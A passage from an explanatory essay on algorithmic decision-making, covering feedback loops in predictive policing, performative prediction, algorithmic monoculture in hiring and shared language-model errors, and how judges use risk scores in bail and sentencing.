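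In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the proportional rule with an urn model. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, A's share of the balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, that value averages 60% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If it starts with 6 red and 4 black, the average is still 60% but the standard deviation is about 15 points, so a few early chance events can permanently set the split.

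When the crime rates differ even slightly, the proportional rule does worse. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol, because recorded crime depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of patrols. Suppose the police base each month's patrols on last month's records, starting from an even split. In the first month they record 1.1 times as many crimes in the district with 10% more crime, so in the second month they send 1.1 times as many patrols there and record 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as many crimes. After a year of updates that district gets 76% of the patrols, and after two years 91%, although it has only 52% of the crime.

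Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some records before the software receives them. If A gets 60% of the patrols, the police discard 60% of the records of crimes that patrols find there, and 40% of those from B. In the example, that leaves 2.4 crimes a day from each district. The police can do this without access to the software's code. But the method assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate everywhere. If officers record minor offences in one district and ignore them in the other, the corrected counts will still be biased.

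### Oakland and Los Angeles

The best-known study of such a loop is a simulation, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). It applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, to drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm works rather like a model of earthquakes, in that each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby for a while. Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city.

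Using the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity reflects bias in the initial training data. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin.

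Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same data. For Oakland's two busiest neighbourhoods, the estimates of drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the first, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Discarding records brought the share back to about 57%. Residents' reports also weaken the loop, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the software gives equal weight to residents' reports and patrols' discoveries, the first neighbourhood's share is about 60% by Ensign and colleagues' formula, which is only slightly too high. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime equally reliably, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

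There is little field evidence. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, blamed the scarcity of independent reviews on companies that had not released their raw data, and pointed out that the Oakland study did not involve actual predictions. The main field test is *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which reanalysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the result because they co-founded PredPol.

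Officers in the trial got a daily map with 20 small target areas, chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst. A random draw decided which, and the officers weren't told. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. The share of crimes that led to an arrest was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions, and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5%, against 14.9% on the analysts' days).

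This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' choices did. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops. The software learned mainly from burglaries and car thefts that victims had reported, not from arrests, and the maps switched at random from day to day, so a loop had little chance to build up. The Oakland simulation is still a reason for concern about software that learns from what patrols find.

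### Predictions that change what they predict

In the policing example, the amount of crime stays the same and only the records change. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

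Suppose a borrower's real chance of default is 10% plus half of whatever the bank predicts. If the bank starts by predicting 30%, then 25% of these borrowers default. The bank retrains its model and predicts 25%, and 22.5% default. With more retraining, the predictions settle at 20%, and 20% of borrowers default. A bank that started at 5% would also end up at 20%, so this loop removes the starting error.

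Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that retraining reaches such a point if the predictions don't affect the data too strongly and some technical conditions hold. A stable point can still be a bad one. At 20% the bank's model is perfectly calibrated, so checking its predictions against outcomes would reveal no problem, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the interest rate.

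The stable model, the one retraining settles on, is not always the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose odds depend partly on the prediction. In one example, the stable prediction is a 63% chance of heads, which is exactly right. Predicting 70% makes the coin land heads 65% of the time. That prediction is off by five points, but its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A bank could likewise reduce its error on a very risky borrower by making default almost certain.

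*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when a model strongly influences what it predicts. In one example, a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions more prominence. Suppose the real watch time is 10 minutes, which reflects the video's quality, plus 1.5 times the prediction. Starting from 30 minutes, the predictions rise to 55, then 92.5, and keep growing. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. If the penalty halves each new prediction, the sequence becomes 30, 27.5, 25.6 and so on towards 20. The final prediction is half the real watch time of 40 minutes, but a video of twice the quality would get twice the prediction, so the ranking is right.

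This result is more optimistic than the policing example, but it depends on part of the data being outside the model's influence. The 10 minutes for quality keep pulling the predictions towards the right ranking, and crimes that residents report do the same for the police. If half of each month's records came from residents, and both districts reported equally, A's share of patrols would fall from 60% to 55%, then 52.5%, and on towards 50%. Without such reports, it would stay at 60%.

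The ranking can also go wrong if predictions influence some cases more than others. Suppose two equally good videos each get 10 minutes of watch time from their quality, plus half of the predicted watch time for one video and three quarters of it for the other. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 20 and 40 minutes. Both predictions are accurate and stable, so retraining would never reveal that the videos are equally good. Hardt's proofs also assume that the model never removes any kind of case from the data entirely, an assumption that fails when every patrol goes to district A.

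### Models that learn from models

Language models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. Research has found that repeated training of this kind can degrade quality, an effect known as model collapse. Hardt's analysis supports the more reassuring view that enough real data keeps the process stable. A survey of the field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes an earlier proof that retraining stabilizes if the share of generated data is small enough.

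In the simplest case, each new model reproduces the mix of text it learned from. If 60% of that text comes from the previous model and 40% from people, a 10-point leaning that the first model introduced shrinks to 6 points, then 3.6. If all of the text comes from models, the leaning stays at 10 points. But models can exaggerate what they learn, as the one that marked science tests did. If each model multiplied a leaning by 1.5, the leaning would shrink very slowly with 60% generated text (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9) and grow with 70% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Text written by people cannot remove a bias that came from people, because each new batch brings it back.

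### How users pick up a model's bias

The people who use a model can also be part of a feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the 100 sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time on new faces.

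Fifty new people then did the task with the model. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, learned the model's and could then change theirs. Their first answers, given before they learned the model's, were "sad" 61% of the time in the last of six rounds, up from 50% before they worked with the model. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with people who had learned from the first group's answers, the new participants' judgments did not become more biased.

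The model's exaggeration came from noise in its training data. Glickman and Sharot trained the same model on labels that leaned towards "sad" by 3 percentage points but differed in accuracy:

| Training labels | Leaning of the labels | Leaning of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for a few switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| The participants' answers (63% correct) | 3 points | 15 points |
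| Random | 3 points | 50 points |

With random labels, the faces don't help predict the label, so the model does best by always answering "sad", which matches the labels 53% of the time. This counts against the claim that algorithms remove noise and leave bias no worse, because here the noisier the judges were, the more a consistent model trained on their labels exaggerated their bias.

A second experiment tested how three algorithms affected 120 people, who estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. The accurate algorithm was always correct, the biased one gave answers about 25 points too high, and the noisy one was right on average, but its errors were as large on average as the biased one's. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and by more in a longer follow-up, while the noisy one did not bias them. The accurate algorithm reduced their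 average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People seem to learn a steady error from a machine much more readily than a scattered one. They also underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, thinking the accurate one had affected them more when the two effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were White men. After viewing these pictures, people chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of a control group who viewed abstract patterns did not change significantly. These experiments were short, and nobody knows how long the effects last. They also did not complete the feedback loop, because nobody trained a new model on the answers of the people the first model had influenced.

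### Why inconsistency can expose a mistake

A feedback loop continues as long as nobody tries the option that looks worse in the data. Inconsistent people sometimes try it by chance, which is how the noisy recruiters in Cowgill's analysis could provide data that helps correct a model's bias. A fixed rule never tries it by chance, and a bank that replaces all its officers with one model also loses the people who would have disagreed with a decision.

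Noise is a wasteful way to get this benefit, because most of the accidents yield no useful information. Cowgill calls the experiments that human inconsistency produces inefficient and poorly targeted, and says that methods designed for exploration, which means choosing some options partly to learn about them, use randomness far better. In the policing example, a department that sent nine patrols to A and one to B would record nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing by the number of patrols gives one crime per patrol in each district, so the department would discover that the districts are equal without relying on chance to send a patrol to B. Cowgill adds that some people regard deliberate randomisation as taboo or unethical.

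In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without interviewing them, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained two models on the interviews from 2016 and 2017. They then had each model choose whom to interview from the next 16 months of applications, updating it with new results after every 100 applicants.

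The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics are unusual in the data, so it ranks people by the top of their plausible range. An applicant with a predicted chance of 15% that could plausibly be 25% ranks above one with a predicted 20% that could plausibly be 22%.

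| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected far more people whom the company would hire than the recruiters did. But the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model did five points worse on hiring, apparently because it explores, and this gap may shrink as the model learns. In a simulation, Li and colleagues found that exploring models learned more effectively when the quality of applicants changed over time. The exploration bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the greater diversity will last only if the new candidates do well.

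The study's main weakness is that it used past records rather than a live trial, so Li and colleagues had to use the results of similar applicants who got interviews to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. This seems reasonable, because recruiters saw little that the data left out, and candidates chosen by stricter recruiters were no more likely to be hired. The models could also learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed, so even the exploring model depended on the recruiters' choices for its evidence. Hiring depends on the interviewers' judgment, so if they are prejudiced, the model will learn their prejudice more precisely by exploring.

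### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes systems that predict reoffending, and many that screen job applicants, as high-risk. Singh and Castillo warn that using rearrest as a label can reinforce bias through feedback loops, and they point out that the Act requires high-risk systems to reduce this risk. The requirement, in Article 15, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

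The requirement does not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring and predicting reoffending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It is also unclear whether Article 15 would cover a company that freezes its hiring model, so that it no longer learns, but replaces it every year with a new one trained on the people the old one picked. This would create the same loop.

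## What happens when one model replaces many judges

Step 6 of the argument is that replacing people with an algorithm reduces error. The evidence so far is about the accuracy of single decisions, but an algorithm that replaces many judges also changes how their decisions relate to one another. A job applicant rejected by one recruiter can try another employer, where a different recruiter may notice what the first one missed. If both employers use the same model, the second application gets the same answer. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, and call the opposite polyculture.

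### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose that n judges assess the same case and somebody averages their answers. Each judge's error is zero on average and has a mean square of σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Squaring the sum of the errors produces n terms in which a judge's error multiplies itself, which average σ². It also produces n(n − 1) terms in which two judges' errors multiply each other, which average ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives:

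squared error of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding judges shrinks the part with n in it and has no effect on ρ. If one judge's squared error is 100, the formula gives:

| Judges averaged | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 68 |
| 25 | 4 | 61.6 |
| Limit for a very large number | 0 | 60 |

Once each judge's average error is subtracted, ρ is roughly the share of the judges' squared error over many cases that comes from shared case error. The rest is pattern noise, which averaging across judges removes.

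Most courts and companies assign each case to one judge, so the person concerned bears that judge's full squared error of 100. A model with a squared error of 50 would improve on this. It would be worse than the average of five judges with independent errors, but better than the average of any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.6. Whether the model reduces error therefore depends on whether it replaces single judges or a group whose judgments are combined, and on how similar the judges' errors are.

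### How often language models make the same mistake

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an organisation consulting several language models would keep few of the benefits of a panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed this. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula, averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 cuts the squared error by about 15%, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by 53%.

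*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the agreement doesn't prove that the models reason alike. But averaging the models' answers doesn't cancel the errors they share, whatever the cause.

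In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). If 15 models made independent errors and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The models in the test that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one.

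### Two firms and one algorithm

Markets combine judgments even though nobody averages them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that, because of this, a more accurate algorithm can do harm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, each hiring the highest person still available on its ranking, and nobody turns down an offer. Each firm can use either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The two recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking.

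For example, suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. A recruiter recognises the excellent candidate half the time and ranks her first, and otherwise ranks her last. The algorithm recognises her 70% of the time.

| Who ranks the candidates | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
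| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If the other firm keeps its recruiter, switching raises a firm's chance from 37.5% to 52.5%, and if the other firm has already switched, from 32.5% to 35%. So both firms switch, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of 37.5%. The excellent candidate has two separate chances of being noticed when each firm has its own recruiter, but only one when they share an algorithm. The best arrangement overall is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to keep its recruiter, but the second firm would gain by switching.

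In this example, step 6 is therefore true for each firm but false for the two together. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must be better off when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not all. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates and errors that are sometimes very large, the second firm does better by sharing.

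The loss is also usually small. When Kleinberg and Raghavan drew the quality of three candidates at random and gave the rankings bell-curve errors, the shared algorithm made the hires about 4% worse. In a case with three firms, average quality fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. In the example above, the effect appears only if the algorithm recognises the excellent candidate between 67% and 75% of the time. The firms would not both switch to a less accurate algorithm, and a more accurate one would improve the hires. The result disproves step 6 as a general rule, but it gives little reason to reject an algorithm that is much better than the people it replaces.

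### Being rejected everywhere

Another objection concerns the people whom a shared algorithm rejects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by conceding that an employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is being silly but doesn't wrong anyone by that alone. A rejected applicant would have to claim that the employer owed them a duty to run its business more profitably, and it would be odd for an employer to owe applicants that. Discriminating by race or breaking a promise about the job's requirements does wrong applicants, but for different reasons.

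Creel and Hellman's view changes when many employers apply the same arbitrary rule. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data all happened to be bad employees, so the model marks down everybody who went there. If one employer uses the model, a good applicant from Williams can work somewhere else. If most employers use it, that person is shut out of much of the job market. They argue that such a serious harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. If the exclusion is wide, even a rule that serves employers well may not be justified. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not help, because competing companies often train on the same data.

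Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, add a concern that doesn't depend on algorithms making mistakes. They describe an imaginary society in which warriors get all the good things in life and a single contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if everyone had the same training, people with other talents would have no way to succeed. Jain and colleagues worry that shared algorithms can narrow people's options in the same way, especially when they control many opportunities and employers follow them strictly.

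*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every decision maker fails by the share expected if their decisions were independent. If two employers each reject half of the same applicants, independent decisions would leave 25% rejected by both. If 40% are actually rejected by both, the measure is 1.6. In the paper's experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised this measure, while building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

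*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first evidence from real employers. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Pymetrics used 555 different models for 1,746 jobs, but the models scored people on much the same games, and the company kept each applicant's results for 330 days. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have failed all four screenings, and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have failed all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%.

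The second figure covers only about 20 people, because just 522 applicants applied for exactly ten jobs. Independence is also too strict a standard. Employers who want similar skills should reject some of the same people, and the researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. For comparison, they analysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched independence, but the economists had tried to make the applicants equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same ones to be rejected repeatedly. There is good evidence that outcomes cluster under one vendor, but nobody knows how much of the clustering is error.

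Applying to more jobs lowers the chance of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people applied for jobs related to their earlier applications, and they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

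### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most of these charges, although Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm result. Their main reply to the exclusion argument is that a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even if every firm uses the same ranking. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and firms fill every job, ten people go without whether the rankings are shared or separate. If three candidates compete for two jobs and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out under both systems. That happens in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings.

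This reply is right about the number of people, as long as firms move down their lists until they have filled every job. Simulations by Kim and colleagues show that this condition matters. When 20 firms each used a different language model and interviewed only their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random choices would have left out 0.3%. When the firms had a fixed number of jobs to fill, a single shared model was the best system for the applicants who were hired, because they could choose among more firms. It was the worst of the language-model systems for the firms, which missed more of the best applicants.

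It is reasonable to assume a fixed number of places for jobs and universities. The assumption fits lending less well, since a bank may lend to everyone above a certain score, though Hedden and Raghavan think the total amount of credit is roughly fixed. It does not fit bail decisions, because courts have no quota of releases. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to later work.

Creel and Hellman object to the same people losing every time, not only to the number left out. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking will change from year to year. They add that separate rankings can also reject the same person repeatedly. If Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job, and if both firms reverse their rankings the following year, B still gets no job.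 Their first point is fair for algorithms that respond to what people do, but it doesn't help the graduate of Williams, who can't change where they went to college.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination is easier to find when every outcome follows from one ranking. The pymetrics data support this up to a point. Across all jobs, the models passed 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9. American regulators may investigate when the ratio falls below 0.8. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had also pooled all the jobs and found no problem. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of the jobs, which received 26% of Black applicants' applications. They could check this because one company held the records of 156 employers and agreed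 to share them. Using a single vendor therefore makes discrimination easier to find only if outsiders can see the data and know to check each job separately.

### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms give a market more information than one algorithm of the same quality. They cite a proof by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that, if the errors are independent and rarely extreme, a market with enough firms will almost certainly hire only the best candidates. If extreme errors are common, separate algorithms do no better than chance, because the offers go to the candidates whose scores were raised most by error.

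They answer that a single algorithm can be built from all the separate ones, for instance by averaging their scores. They tested this by simulating 1,000 candidates whose quality had a standard deviation of 1, with each firm judging them with an error of 0.5. The combined algorithm hired the best people, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm came last. With ten firms, averaging reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.025, and every firm benefits from all ten estimates instead of only its own.

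This simulation sets ρ at zero, which favours both the combined algorithm and the separate ones. When ρ is 0.77, as it is among the three language models, combining the models gains little, and replacing all three with one loses little. Monoculture does the most harm when it replaces judges whose errors are mostly independent, and the forecasting evidence suggests those judges are more likely to be people than models. But combining people's judgments is also the least practical option. Hedden and Raghavan admit that an algorithm that had to ask every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat its own purpose. Training one model on many managers' past decisions is more practical, but like the copy of the bail judges, the model loses whatever the managers noticed but nobody wrote down.

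Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. They report a proof that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best possible. That guarantee is weak, but the losses in realistic cases are probably much smaller. They consider the loss of exploration a more serious objection than exclusion, but a shared algorithm can be designed to explore.

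### Putting randomness back on purpose

Creel and Hellman's remedy for exclusion is to add randomness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice, so the two models are equally accurate. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman propose that employers pick one of the two models at random for each decision. Juan's chance of being rejected by ten employers in a row is then 1 in 1,024, and the employers' accuracy doesn't fall.

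This proposal deliberately restores some of the noise that Kahneman and colleagues wanted to remove, since two equally qualified people may now get different answers by luck. Choosing between models at random also leaves the squared error of a single model, σ², while averaging two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would cut it by 20%. But averaging produces a single ranking again, so whoever is at the bottom of it will be at the bottom everywhere. Randomising also helps only people on whom the models disagree, so it won't get Juan an interview if every model makes the same mistake about him, as language models often do.

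The philosophical case for lotteries comes from John Broome, who argued in 1991 that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. He thought lotteries should also be used when claims are nearly equal, because it seems wrong for someone whose claim is only slightly weaker to have no chance. On this view, each candidate's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim.

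Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates usually have unequal claims, since some are better qualified. They also say that Broome gives no real argument for a weighted lottery, and that fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, monoculture may come closer to the ideal than polyculture. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, a fixed algorithm that gives them 100% and 0% is closer than a system that gives them 50% each.

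Their reply is a good objection to the claim that polyculture is fairer in general, but not to a lottery between Juan and Alice, who are equally qualified and get different results only because of an arbitrary choice of model. Broome's basic principle covers their case without being extended to unequal claims, and a lottery wouldn't leave the employer worse off. However, the principle applies only to things that can't be divided. A job has to go to one person, but a court that sees no difference between two robbers can sentence both to 6 years, so it has no reason to draw lots.

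## When replacing or advising human judges improves decisions

Algorithms seldom replace human decision-makers entirely. A judge or an admissions officer usually sees the algorithm's output and then decides, so whether error falls depends on how they use it. Studies of real use have found smaller gains than simulations such as the New York bail study predicted. People often disregard good advice, though some have sound reasons for doing so.

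### Replacement, advice and flagging

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) arranges systems by how much they rely on an algorithm, from people deciding alone to a rule making the decision. In between, people see a prediction ("moderate risk"), or a prediction with a recommendation ("release"), and may override it. An algorithm can also just point out inconsistent decisions and leave the person to resolve them.

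The error equation shows what advice can achieve. Suppose judges move a share w of the way from their own figure to the algorithm's. If they all use the same w, then:

noise after advice = (1 − w) × noise before

bias after advice = (1 − w) × judges' bias + w × algorithm's bias

Suppose human judges have no bias and noise of 4 points, and an algorithm has no noise but scores every case 2 points too high.

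| Who decides | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Algorithm alone | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Every judge moves halfway to the algorithm | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Every judge moves 80% of the way | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Half the judges adopt the algorithm's figure and half ignore it | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Here, advising judges works better than replacing them if they move more than 60% of the way toward the algorithm's judgment but not all the way, because what remains of their own opinions offsets some of the algorithm's bias. In the last row, the judges rely on the algorithm as much on average as in the third row, but the error is twice as large because they differ in whether they follow its advice, which adds noise.

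Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (*(De)Noise*, 2024) compared advice with flagging. They asked 643 people recruited online to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. One group saw the estimates of a formula fitted to the prices of other apartments. Two groups reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ordered differently from how most people would, and one of these groups was also told about the disagreement. The table shows how far the review moved the average estimate towards the real price and towards the other participants' average.

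| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Closer to the real price by | Closer to the group's average by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the formula's estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| In random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| In pairs that conflicted with the majority's order | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| In the same kind of pairs, with the conflict pointed out | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

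A second look on its own had almost no effect, and random pairs had almost none either. Advice reduced both noise and error by far the most. Flagging achieved about a third of advice's gain in accuracy and a fifth of its gain in agreement, but it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. The flagging model had learned only from 800 other people's opinions about which of two apartments cost more. A court could build a similar model from its judges' past sentences.

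Flagging pulls everyone towards the majority, so it would spread a mistake that most judges share. It improved accuracy here because the model, trained on majority opinion, ordered 88.5% of pairs correctly. The participants were amateurs who had practised on ten apartments, and experienced professionals would probably change fewer answers.

### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The share actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level.

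Much of the noise therefore remained. Some Kentucky judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge departed from the default about two thirds of the time. These figures come from the years with scores, so they don't show whether judges differed even more before then.

Albright studied the same reform and separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, when the reform added a recommendation not to set money bail for low and moderate levels. Decisions without money bail became 50% more common in those cases. Part of that rise came from judges who had not looked at the risk levels before. Allowing for them, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, in cases near the boundary between moderate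 and high risk.

This is a large effect for a recommendation that added no information. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifts part of the blame to the people who designed the system if a defendant released on it commits a crime. The result is compatible with the small rise in releases, because many defendants who have to post money bail pay it and go home anyway.

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail, so from 2002 judges across the state received a risk score when sentencing people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off, whom the system recommended for a lighter punishment, with nearly identical offenders just above it. Judges responded to the recommendation. Offenders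 just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges gave more prison time to people with high scores and less to people with low ones, but overall neither the rate of imprisonment nor the length of sentences changed. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for lighter punishment received it. The strictest judges followed the recommendation for about 20% of low-risk offenders, and the most lenient for almost 70%. The scores seemed to matter less over time.

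One reason was that young offenders reoffend more and so get high scores, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Compared with older defendants, the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version, conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

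These departures from the score are not noise, and they are mistakes only if preventing crime is the sole purpose of a sentence. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the one in New York, wrongly counted some deliberate leniency as bad prediction. This objection is strong for sentencing, which has several legal purposes, but weaker for bail, where judges are often legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

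### Which overrides helped

A mid-Atlantic US city offers a better test, because its bail judges have that single legal aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. Before each decision, the judge saw two risk scores from 1 to 6, the facts behind them and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

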